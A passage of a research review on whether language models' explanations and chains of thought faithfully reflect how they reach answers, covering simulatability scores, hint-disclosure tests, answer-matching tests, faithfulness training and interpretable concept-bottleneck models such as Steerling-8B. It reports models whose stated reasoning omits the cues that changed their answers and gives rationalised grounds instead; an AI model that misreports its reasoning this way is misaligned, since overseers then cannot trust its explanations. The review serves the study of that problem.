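The study does not test claim (b), that a model explains its correct labels better than its wrong ones, but it includes a related result. The models rated their own confidence as high, medium or low. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 11.9 points for high-confidence answers, 10.2 for medium and 4.5 for low, while label accuracy was 57.3%, 58.1% and 67.8%. Explanations therefore helped observers least where the labels were most accurate, although the models rarely chose "low", so the figures for that group are the least representative.

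### Highly misleading explanations

Explanations can improve observers' predictions on average even though some of them are badly misleading. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. The rate of highly misleading explanations was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B and 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B. For the larger models they list, it ranged from 5.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 8.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5). Gemma 3 27B labels far less accurately than Gemini 3 Pro but had a lower rate, 6.2% against 7.8%.

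In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car with failed brakes should continue ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that a car should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

The count includes cases in which the observers would also have been wrong without the explanation, so the rates overstate how often explanations cause the error. Some models also answer the same question differently on different occasions, so no explanation can make their answers fully predictable. For Qwen 3 32B, this inconsistency limits NSG to 77.8%, still more than twice the 35.6% it achieved.

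NSG also varies by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes records to 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. All four Gemma models had negative scores on the dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on them, which a user would not expect from its overall NSG of 33.7%.

### Tests that depend on errors

Mayne and colleagues developed NSG partly because many older tests of faithfulness depend on the model making errors. A common test, for example, adds a misleading hint to a question and checks whether the explanation mentions the hint's influence. Better models follow fewer misleading hints, so the test produces fewer errors to examine. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem.

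Suppose researchers add a misleading hint to 1,000 questions. A weak model changes its answer on 300 and fails to mention the hint in 200 of them. A strong model changes its answer on 6 and fails to mention the hint in 4. Both omit the hint in two-thirds of the answers it changed, though six cases are too few to estimate the strong model's rate reliably. If the researchers divide by all 1,000 questions instead, the rates are 20% and 0.4%, and the strong model seems fifty times as faithful. That difference comes entirely from the strong model's resistance to hints, so the explanation score again partly measures accuracy.

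Earlier studies often used only questions that the model answered wrongly. Qwen3.5-397B rarely gave a consistently wrong answer to the exam questions in MMLU, so Karvonen and colleagues had to include hints towards correct answers.

NSG can be measured even when the model makes no mistakes, but its signal can also weaken as observers get better at predicting the model. Without explanations, Qwen 3 32B predicted 65.0% of the models' answers, and explanations added 11.9 points. Gemini 3 Flash predicted 79.4% on its own, and the same explanations added only 4.8 points. Normalizing narrows this difference but does not remove it, as NSG was 34% for Qwen and 23% for Gemini.

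### How much depends on the observer

Language models make convenient observers, but they may solve the task themselves and make little use of the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had mislabelled half the test inputs, so an observer that always chose the gold label would score 50%. Given only the task description and the class names, observers scored above 70% on several datasets, so they shared at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Explanations slightly improved the scores of three of the four observers and did not improve the fourth's.

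The content of the explanations seemed to matter little. For a classifier of professions, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another used "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the class. Observers scored 71.2% with either method.

Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" stops observers from solving the task directly, but it rewards explanations that reveal what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that only told the observer which class each label represented (for example, that "Class_0" meant "surgeon"), and it beat every real explanation method.

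Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the classifier's F1 was only 0.541. The measured gain from explanations may therefore be larger on tasks where labels are less accurate, simply because observers have more to learn.

Karvonen and colleagues studied unexpected model behaviour in real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained models to explain such behaviour and gave the explanations to observers, who had to predict the effect of edits such as this renaming. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

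Training has worked better in a narrower setting. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to explain the principles by which it accepts or refuses requests, and raised its NSG from −0.09 to 0.81. Training only the explanations reduced compliance with harmful requests less than training the model's behaviour did. Training both gave the best combination of predictability and safety. The trade-off in that experiment was between those two and did not involve label accuracy.

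Explanations barely improved people's predictions in the one recent study that tested people directly. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to variations on StrategyQA questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. The difference is 14 correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be due to chance.

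Language models acting as observers in the same study gained far more, about 31 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But they could decline to guess, and a refusal seems to have counted as an error, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. Their predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, which makes them a poor substitute for people on this task.

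The participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. One participant made a correct prediction, then changed it after reading a persuasive detail that had no bearing on what GPT-4 would answer.

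## Whether written reasoning becomes less faithful as accuracy rises

It is doubtful that a chain of thought produced a model's answer if the model would have given the same answer without it. Readers may assume it did because it comes before the answer. More accurate models can answer more questions without a chain of thought, so their written reasoning might be less faithful. This would be the opposite of claim (a), that more accurate models explain better.

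### The same answer with and without reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how far a model's answers depend on its chain of thought. In one question, the model had to work out what share of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. It multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6% and chose 4.67% from the answer options, so its answer depended on the written reasoning.

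Researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning of a model with 175 billion parameters. In a separate test, called early answering, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. In both tests, the score is higher when the answer changes more often.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Early answering | Added mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
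| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
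| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Lanham and colleagues point out that these scores are only weakly related to how much accuracy the reasoning adds. On LogiQA, reasoning adds only one point, yet only AQuA's answers depend on it more. The scores are much more strongly related to accuracy itself. Across the eight tasks, the early-answering score has a correlation of −0.94 with accuracy without reasoning.

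To compare models of different sizes, the researchers used a simpler test with only two conditions, the full chain of thought and none. If a model gave the same answer in both, they counted it as not relying on its reasoning. On six of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer most often, so it scored as the most faithful. Smaller models gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, and the 175-billion-parameter model more often gave the same answer either way. On addition problems, the two answers matched more often for larger models and for easier sums.

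Lanham and colleagues concluded that only models "of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to reason faithfully on a given task. They suggested that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model. The 13-billion-parameter figure describes one family of models from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest, but the argument applies to any accurate model.

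### Accuracy sets a minimum score

Write *a* for accuracy with reasoning and *b* for accuracy without it. The model is wrong on a share 1 − *a* of the questions in one condition and 1 − *b* in the other. Even if it never misses the same question twice, it is right both times on the rest:

share of matching answers ≥ 1 − (1 − *a*) − (1 − *b*) = *a* + *b* − 1

Each question has only one correct answer, so two correct answers always match. A model with 95% accuracy in both conditions must therefore give matching answers at least 90% of the time, so its measured unfaithfulness is at least 90% regardless of its reasoning. A model with 30% accuracy in both conditions has no such minimum. On four-option questions, its answers would match about 25% of the time if its errors were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options.

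Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the test on three families of open models. The table compares their figures for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with the minimum that its accuracy implies.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Lowest possible match | Actual match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 26.0% | 35.4% | 0% | 39.4% |
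| TruthfulQA | 42.0% | 45.8% | 0% | 57.0% |
| LogiQA | 43.9% | 41.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| MMLU | 54.8% | 64.4% | 19.2% | 56.6% |
| HellaSwag | 72.0% | 62.7% | 34.7% | 69.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 75.2% | 74.2% | 49.4% | 73.8% |
| ARC Challenge | 76.7% | 76.6% | 53.3% | 76.4% |
| ARC Easy | 92.4% | 91.8% | 84.2% | 91.9% |

Accuracy alone guarantees 84.2 of the 91.9 points on ARC Easy but none on AQuA, so the AQuA score can reflect how much the model relies on its reasoning.

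The same arithmetic probably explains the addition results. Two wrong answers are unlikely to match, so the share of matching answers is close to the share of problems the model gets right both times. That share rises with larger models and easier problems.

### Models with a favourite letter

Bentham and colleagues found a different fault with small models. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 99.6% of ARC Challenge questions because it chose the same letter almost every time. Its accuracy was no better than guessing. On TruthfulQA, it scored 100% without reasoning because the correct answer was always A in the original file. Its accuracy fell to 26% when the researchers shuffled the options.

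They corrected for this by measuring how often a model picks the same letter after a shuffle, with no reasoning in either case:

*N* = share of questions on which the model picks the same letter before and after the options are shuffled

corrected score = share of matching answers with and without reasoning / *N*

A model that always picks A has an *N* of 1, so dividing by *N* leaves its score unchanged. An accurate model picks the correct answer wherever it moves, and with four options, a random shuffle puts that answer back under its old letter only a quarter of the time, so *N* is about 0.25. If the accurate model's answers match on 90% of questions, its corrected score is 0.90 / 0.25 = 3.6, which is above 1 and so can't be a proportion. A model that picks half its answers by letter and half by content has an *N* of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625.

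Higher accuracy therefore raises the corrected score both by increasing the number of matching answers and by lowering the number they are divided by. Accuracy explained almost none of the variation in scores between models and tasks before the correction (*R*² = 0.025) and most of it afterwards (*R*² = 0.740). Some of that increase comes from removing the letter bias, which had given the weakest models very high scores, and some comes from the division itself.

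Bentham and colleagues also ran a check that avoids the division. They shuffled the options differently for the two conditions, then compared the chosen answers themselves rather than their letters. The small Pythia model's share of matching answers on ARC Challenge fell from 99.6% to 23.0%, while the share for the largest Llama 2 model hardly changed (76.4% to 75.2%). Without the flawed correction, the score tracked accuracy even more closely, with an *R*² of 0.862.

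The 13-billion-parameter peak did not appear in the other model families. In Llama 2, the scores suggest that faithfulness fell from the smallest size, 7 billion parameters, onward. In Pythia, the turning point was at 1 billion, and most of the curve disappeared after the correction. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model is automatically less faithful, and advise against using the share of changed answers to measure faithfulness.

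### Unneeded reasoning and misreported reasoning

The test shows whether a model needed its chain of thought to answer correctly, but a chain of thought the model didn't need can still accurately describe how it reached the answer. Suppose a model has memorised that 12 × 12 is 144 and writes, "I remember that 12 × 12 is 144." It would give the same answer without that sentence, so the test counts the sentence as unfaithful even though it is true. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful, and argue only that there is less reason to expect it to be.

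*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. Reasoning has causal faithfulness if the answer depends on it, and explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model decided. An explanation written after the label can have only explanatory faithfulness.

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured both properties in eight models, mostly on questions where reasoning adds little accuracy. The models gave an answer before any reasoning and again after each step. Ordinary instruction-tuned models changed their first answer in 25% of cases, and models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length did so in 24%. Distilled models, which learn by imitating the output of a stronger reasoning model, changed theirs in 65%.

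The instruction-tuned models often matched the distilled ones in final accuracy, so models that label equally well can rely on their reasoning to very different degrees. The distilled models started out much less certain, and many of their changes of answer corrected an initial mistake. Their confidence in the final answer often jumped only at the last step. Reasoning could also have an effect without changing the answer, as in the reasoning model QwQ-32B, whose confidence still moved noticeably.

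### Hidden cues in the prompt

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a more direct test of misreporting in 2023. They put solved examples in the prompt that biased the model towards a particular answer. The models' answers followed the bias, but their reasoning gave other grounds and did not mention it. Later versions of the test compute

disclosure rate = (answers that switch to the cued option and credit the cue) / (answers that switch to the cued option)

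This formula includes neither accuracy nor the share of matching answers, so a high score is possible at any level of accuracy. But more accurate models follow fewer misleading cues, which leaves fewer answers to examine.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used a black square as the cue. The prompt gave easy questions with a square beside each correct option, then an exam question with a square beside an option that might be wrong. When a model switched to the marked option, its reasoning should have mentioned the square. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models without reasoning training, mentioned it 3% of the time. The rate was 17% for the reasoning model from Qwen, 25% for the one from DeepSeek and 35% for the one from Google's Gemini family.

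Reasoning models are generally more accurate, so this result does not fit the idea that accuracy makes reasoning less faithful. It is weak evidence that accuracy makes reasoning more faithful, because the models were also trained differently. Even the best of them did not mention the cue in about two-thirds of the cases where it had changed the answer.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues used two other cues: a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and hidden-looking metadata that lists an answer. They combined these with their step-by-step measurements to see whether reasoning that influences the answer also discloses the cue. In two small distilled models, reasoning that did not acknowledge the cue often still raised confidence in the cued answer, much as reasoning that acknowledged it did. In QwQ-32B, confidence in the cued answer started high and stayed flat, even when the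 reasoning acknowledged the cue. The answer-matching test would give the distilled models better scores here, even where their reasoning did not acknowledge the cue and QwQ-32B's did.

The cue test has weaknesses. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that a model may mention a hint only when checking its finished answer, so a word search may count the mention as disclosure even if the hint had no influence. Lewis-Lim and colleagues guard against this by having GPT-4.1 check whether the reasoning names the cue as a reason for the answer. The test also covers only influences that researchers plant, so reasoning that cites a black square may still omit other influences.

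### Inserting a word and checking for it

Siegel and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, covering 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. They inserted a word into the input and recorded whether the model's label changed and whether its new explanation mentioned the word. In one example, the premise is that a teacher is telling students to be quiet in a museum, and the hypothesis is that the teacher wants the class to enjoy the trip. Adding "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's label from neutral to contradiction, and the new explanation mentioned the word.

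In another example, the premise is that a man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. The same model gave neutral a probability of 99.8%. When the word "greyish" was added to describe the building, the model gave entailment a probability of 93.8%. The explanation it generated was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of the colour.

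The simplest score is the share of label-changing words that the explanation mentions. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole input every time. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count mentions of words that made no difference. Write *t* for the share of label-changing words that the explanations mention, *f* for the share of other inserted words that they mention, and *k* for the number of label-changing words divided by the number of others. Their phi-CCT score is the correlation between changing the label and appearing in the explanation:

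phi-CCT = √*k* × (*t* − *f*) / √[ (*tk* + *f*) × ((1 − *t*)*k* + 1 − *f*) ]

Repeating everything makes *t* and *f* equal, so it earns no credit. But the score also depends on how often insertions change the label. Suppose a model mentions 60% of the inserted words that change its label and 20% of the rest. Its phi-CCT is 0.41 if half the insertions change the label but 0.10 if one in a hundred does, although the explanations are just as informative.

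The researchers propose F-AUROC, the area under a curve of *t* against *f*, to remove this dependence. They get several points on the curve by asking for explanations of different lengths. With only one point, the area is (1 + *t* − *f*) / 2, which is 0.70 for this model in both cases. An uninformative explanation scores 0.5.

All the scores improved with accuracy, and with model size within each family. F-AUROC had the strongest relationship. This supports claim (a) for explanatory faithfulness. Phi-CCT's sensitivity to rare changes probably does not explain the improvement, because if more accurate models ignore irrelevant words, their labels change less often, which would lower their phi-CCT scores.

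Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that larger models score better because they decide more as people do, without reporting their decisions any better. When an accurate model changes its label, the inserted word may more often be one that matters, such as "exultantly". Any sensible explanation would mention such a word, even if the model had no access to its own reasons. A weak model may change its label because of a word like "greyish", which no sensible explanation would mention.

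Such tests can also favour accurate models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that the label they gave it would change, then checked whether it did. Model size correlated at 0.87 with the share of successful edits, and larger models' edits also overlapped more with human rationales.

When a model changes "I love this film" to "I hate this film", the correct label changes too, so the model passes automatically if it labels both versions correctly. If its accuracy is 95% on the originals and 95% on edits of this kind, it must pass at least 90% of the time. The calculation is the same as for matching answers, except that higher accuracy now raises the faithfulness score.

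The upward trend may also level off. Mayne and colleagues suggest, based on their simulatability results, that model size matters only up to a modest level of ability. They also found that more reasoning effort brought limited gains. They reached the same conclusions when observers saw the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users.

### Faithfulness of right and wrong answers

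*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of claim (b), that a model explains its correct answers better than its wrong ones. Two experts judged whether individual chains of thought were faithful. Four models produced the chains while answering questions from LogiQA, TruthfulQA, AQuA and a set of advanced biomedical questions.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share faithful |
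|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 | 77% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 48% |

The correlation between correctness and faithfulness is 0.286, which Shen and colleagues call weak. Still, the experts judged the reasoning faithful 28 percentage points more often for correct answers than for wrong ones, which supports claim (b). But nearly half of the wrong answers also had reasoning that the experts judged faithful, and almost a quarter of the correct answers lacked such reasoning.

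Question difficulty may explain some of the gap. On LogiQA, the experts judged 38% of the reasoning on hard questions unfaithful, compared with 18% on easy ones. If hard questions cause both errors and unfaithful reasoning, the two will occur together even if neither causes the other.

Shen and colleagues also report that wrong answers tend to come with faithful reasoning in logic and mathematics, and with unfaithful reasoning in tasks that depend on knowledge, but their counts show little difference. The reasoning was faithful for 84 of 165 wrong answers (51%) on AQuA and LogiQA together, and for 105 of 228 (46%) on TruthfulQA and the biomedical questions. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

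The differences between models are clearer and mostly support claim (a). The two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, produced 206 and 182 correct answers with faithful reasoning, compared with 217 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B combined. Llama and Qwen produced 141 of the 204 wrong answers with unfaithful reasoning. On AQuA, however, Qwen was more accurate than Llama (88.6% against 75.3%) but had more unfaithful reasoning (26% against 22%). With at most 100 questions per model, the gap in unfaithful reasoning is about four chains of thought.

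All of these results depend on people judging faithfulness by reading, which Jacovi and Goldberg say is impossible. The experts looked for faults in the text, such as skipped steps and one-sided treatment of the options. In one case, a model had to say what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from the Greek for "deep sleep" and has kept that meaning, and correctly concluded that it never stood for anything. The experts marked this as unfaithful because they thought the model had overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, but the conclusion follows from that reasoning.

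Their judgements also showed little agreement with the early-answering test. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.15 to 0.39 across the 16 combinations of model and task, with a median of about 0.05, close to chance. Whether reasoning looks wrong to a reader is evidently a poor guide to whether the model needed it.

### Training for faithful explanations

If faithfulness and accuracy conflicted, training a model to be more faithful should make it less accurate, as claim (c) predicts. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained two sizes of Tulu 2, a version of Llama 2, on three labelling tasks. For each input, they masked one word at a time to find the word that most affected the model's label. They then used that word to build training explanations in three styles:

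- Attribution: the model names the most important word.
- Redaction: it rewrites the text with that word masked.
- Counterfactual: it changes one word so that its label will change.

An explanation passes the test if masking or changing the word in question changes the label. The table shows the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy and the share of its explanations that passed, before and after training.

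| Task | Style | Accuracy | Faithful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short posts | Attribution | 71.2% → 78.8% | 14.0% → 25.5% |
| | Redaction | 71.2% → 77.3% | 11.0% → 20.4% |
| | Counterfactual | 71.2% → 79.5% | 30.3% → 59.5% |
| SNLI | Attribution | 81.4% → 65.3% | 17.7% → 29.9% |
| | Redaction | 81.4% → 70.3% | 31.7% → 30.6% |
| | Counterfactual | 81.4% → 69.8% | 24.3% → 19.2% |
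| News topics | Attribution | 81.5% → 59.7% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| | Redaction | 81.5% → 80.7% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| | Counterfactual | 81.5% → 81.8% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, but their own figures show one. Over both model sizes, accuracy fell by 4.5 points on average. It rose in five of the six sentiment comparisons and fell in all six on SNLI. In the smaller model, attribution training cut accuracy on news topics from 75.0% to 53.2%. Some losses were between 11 and 22 points, which is too large to be chance on test sets of about 5,000 texts each.

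However, the losses are not a consistent trade-off. The larger model improved on both measures in every style on sentiment, but got worse on both in two of the three styles on SNLI.

The researchers also trained the same models on gold labels alone. Accuracy rose to about 90% on every task, but the share of faithful explanations fell in 12 of 18 comparisons, including all six on news topics.

This is weaker evidence of a conflict than it seems, because the test depends on how easily a label changes. Even the training explanations, which Doi and colleagues built from the most influential word, passed only 30% to 34% of the time for attribution on the sentiment task. If training on gold labels makes a model's labels more stable, fewer single words can change them, so even an accurate report of the most important word will fail more often. Conversely, the labels of the models trained on explanations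 may have become easier to change when accuracy on news topics fell by 22 points, which would raise the score.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning instead. They inserted a random word or a user's opinion into questions, such as a remark that a teacher favours option C. The model earned a reward for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if the insertion had changed its answer, and for leaving it out if not. On test questions with inserted opinions, phi-CCT rose from 0.038 to 0.664 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.058 to 0.607 for Qwen3-8B. With inserted words, it rose from 0.048 to 0.536 for Llama and from 0.210 to 0.404 for Qwen.

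For inserted opinions, the improvement carried over to unfamiliar datasets, where the scores reached 0.246 for Llama and 0.691 for Qwen. It hardly carried over for inserted random words, with scores of 0.070 and 0.093. Training the models only to say whether an insertion had changed their answer did not teach them to mention it in their explanations.

Cheah and colleagues did not measure whether accuracy changed, so their results do not test claim (c). They determined which insertions mattered from each model's answers before training. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from answers shifting during training to fit those earlier records.

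## What it costs to build a language model that can be read

A model that has learned to mention what changed its answer still generates its explanation separately from the computation that produces the answer. Developers can instead make a model interpretable by design, by restricting its computation so that people can follow it. Rudin recommends this mainly for tables whose columns have a clear meaning, and text has no such columns. Two recent designs try to give language models something similar. One sends the model's predictions through named concepts, and the other removes most of the connections between the model's parts. Both can be used to test claim (c), that making a model explainable lowers its accuracy.

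### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each number is supposed to stand for something a person can name. A bottleneck for film reviews might label "The plot drags but the acting is superb" as follows (the numbers are invented):

1. A neural network reads the review and scores every concept on a fixed list, giving 0.9 to "praises the acting" and 0.8 to "complains about the plot".
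2. The model multiplies each score by a learned weight, here +2 and −1.5, which gives 1.8 and −1.2.
3. It adds the results. The total is 0.6, which is above zero, so the label is "positive".

The first step remains unreadable, but the last two are as readable as a list of word weights. A user who disagrees with a concept score can change it and see how that affects the label.

Suppose a review says "I walked out after an hour" and no concept on the list covers this. A hard bottleneck cannot use the sentence, because its last step receives only the concept scores. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that hard bottlenecks often lose accuracy because they discard such information. Hybrid bottlenecks add a side channel of unnamed numbers to carry it, but the model may then label from the side channel without using the concepts.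 CB-LLM, a hybrid for language models, uses adversarial training to remove information about the named concepts from the side channel.

A hybrid's accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows how much of each prediction comes from the named concepts. That share is the natural measure of explanation quality for this design.

### How Steerling-8B works

The largest test so far is Steerling-8B, a hybrid with 8 billion parameters that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built at the company Guide Labs and describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Guide Labs serves the model to users through its product Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in showing that making a model readable has few drawbacks.

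The model's concepts come from an automated system that tagged millions of documents, merged the tags into 33,732 concepts and marked which concepts appear in each passage of the training text. In a blind test, people rated how well a concept's name fitted the words typical of it. The system's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50.

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which means that it fills in blanked-out tokens, here in blocks of 64, instead of writing strictly from left to right. At each blank it works as follows:

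1. The main network produces a hidden state *h*, a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises the context.
2. A small network scores the 33,732 named concepts. Another scores 101,196 unnamed ones, whose meanings the model settles for itself during training.
3. Each concept has its own learned vector. Multiplying the vectors by their scores and adding them up gives *k* for the named concepts and *u* for the unnamed ones. The remainder is *ε* = *h* − *k* − *u*.
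4. The last layer gives every possible token *y* a score, called a logit, using a vector *W*ᵧ for that token:

logit(*y*) = *k* · *W*ᵧ + *u* · *W*ᵧ + *ε* · *W*ᵧ

Because *k* is itself a sum over concepts, the first term splits into one contribution per named concept. For the blank in "The striker scored a late ___", the logit of "goal" might break down like this (again with invented numbers):

| Source | Contribution |
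|---|---|
| "football" (named) | 3.6 |
| "news reporting" (named) | 0.4 |
| All unnamed concepts | 2.5 |
| Remainder | 0.5 |

Madsen and colleagues measure concept contribution, the share of the logit that comes from named and unnamed concepts, ignoring plus and minus signs. Here it is 6.5 / 7.0 = 0.93, although the named concepts supply only 4.0 / 7.0 = 0.57. Steerling's average is 0.876 before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Because that average includes unnamed concepts, it does not measure how much of a prediction a person could read by name.

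The three parts add up to *h* by definition, so the last layer of the finished model receives the same numbers it would receive without the split. This exactness does not make the split informative, because any vector can be split exactly using any set of concepts. Training makes it informative by penalising wrong concept scores, a large remainder and overlap between the named and unnamed parts. Training also drops the remainder at random so that the model learns not to depend on it.

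Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder after testing a model with about 1.5 billion parameters without it. Concept contribution necessarily rose to 1.0, but the prediction loss ended well above that of an otherwise identical model with the remainder. Accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best of four endings to a text, was about 31%, compared with 36% for the model with the remainder and 25% for guessing. This comparison supports claim (c) because the two models differ only in whether everything has to pass through the concepts.

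### What the scaling experiments measured

The main experiment compares models with and without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models in both versions, at several sizes and several budgets of compute (the amount of calculation spent on training). Their measure of capability is loss, the average of −log *p* for the correct token, where lower is better. For each budget *C* they found the model size with the lowest loss, and then fitted the curve

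lowest loss = *a* × *C*^α

A more negative α means loss falls faster as compute grows. The percentages in the table are the drop in loss that each α implies when compute increases tenfold.

| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | −0.060 (12.9%) | −0.070 (14.9%) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (11.5%) | −0.072 (15.3%) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that readability imposes a small, fixed offset that does not grow with scale. They express the offset as a change in exponents, so a developer cannot tell from it how much worse a readable model would be at a given budget.

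The exponents also make the concept models look better than they probably are. All sizes use the same concept library, so the concept module takes up a much larger share of the small models. It increases one network from 9.2 million to 82.8 million parameters, but accounts for only about 4% of Steerling's total. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this handicap raises the loss of the smallest concept models and makes the curve steeper. A second fit, which estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, gives 1.193 for left-to-right models with concepts and 1.857 for those without. This difference more likely comes from the fit, which has wide margins of error, than from a real advantage that would let concept models eventually overtake ordinary ones, because an extra requirement should not lower the best achievable loss.

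The paired comparison covers less than two orders of magnitude of compute, although the paper describes the experiments as covering three. The largest budget is 17 times the smallest for the ordinary models and 31 times for the concept models. Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest concept model in the comparison. Extrapolating from the small concept models predicted its loss fairly well, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72. But Steerling has no matching ordinary model, so we can't tell how much the concepts reduce performance at 8 billion parameters.

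Madsen and colleagues also tested whether readability itself improves with compute. All four of their measures improved in both types of model. The table compares Steerling's scores before instruction tuning with the scores predicted from compute alone, based on the small models' results.

| Measure | Better if | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (errors in spotting concepts) | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
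| Overlap of named and unnamed parts | lower | 2.157 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Alignment of concept vectors with names (1 to 5) | higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

This resembles claim (a), that more accurate models explain better, with size and training data driving both. The first three measures reflect things the model trains on, so we would expect them to improve with more training. Concept loss is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose a typical passage contains 10 of the 33,732 concepts and all the concepts are equally common. A model that ignored the text and used each concept's average frequency as its predicted probability would have a loss of about 0.0027, not far above Steerling's 0.002.

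Alignment is better evidence, because pretraining does not reward it directly. A language model scores alignment by rating how well the tokens that a concept's vector favours most match the concept's name. Alignment rose mainly with the amount of training data, while concept detection and separation improved mainly with model size.

More training did not always improve Steerling's scores. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining and then fell back, and overlap rose sharply in the last third. Instruction tuning raised overlap again, from 1.546 to 2.863, though contribution and alignment improved slightly.

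*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) warns that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. Steerling's results do not rule this out. A larger model may identify "football" more reliably and still combine its concepts in ways nobody can trace, because the network that computes the concept scores remains unreadable.

### Steerling against other models

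Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling with open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on seven benchmarks before instruction tuning and six after it. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the scores are close to label accuracy.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
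| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | n/a |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling's average is about 11% below the average of the other six models, which fits the paper's description of "within approximately 10%". It is 23% below the average for OLMo 2, the best of the six. After instruction tuning, Steerling's average is 26% below that of the other five models.

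These gaps could overstate how much readability lowers performance, because the other models had more compute. They could also understate it, because Steerling is newer and may have had better training data. When Madsen and colleagues continued training Steerling on a mixture with more mathematics and code, its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, rose from 14.0% to 44.4%. A change that large could easily hide the performance lost to a concept module.

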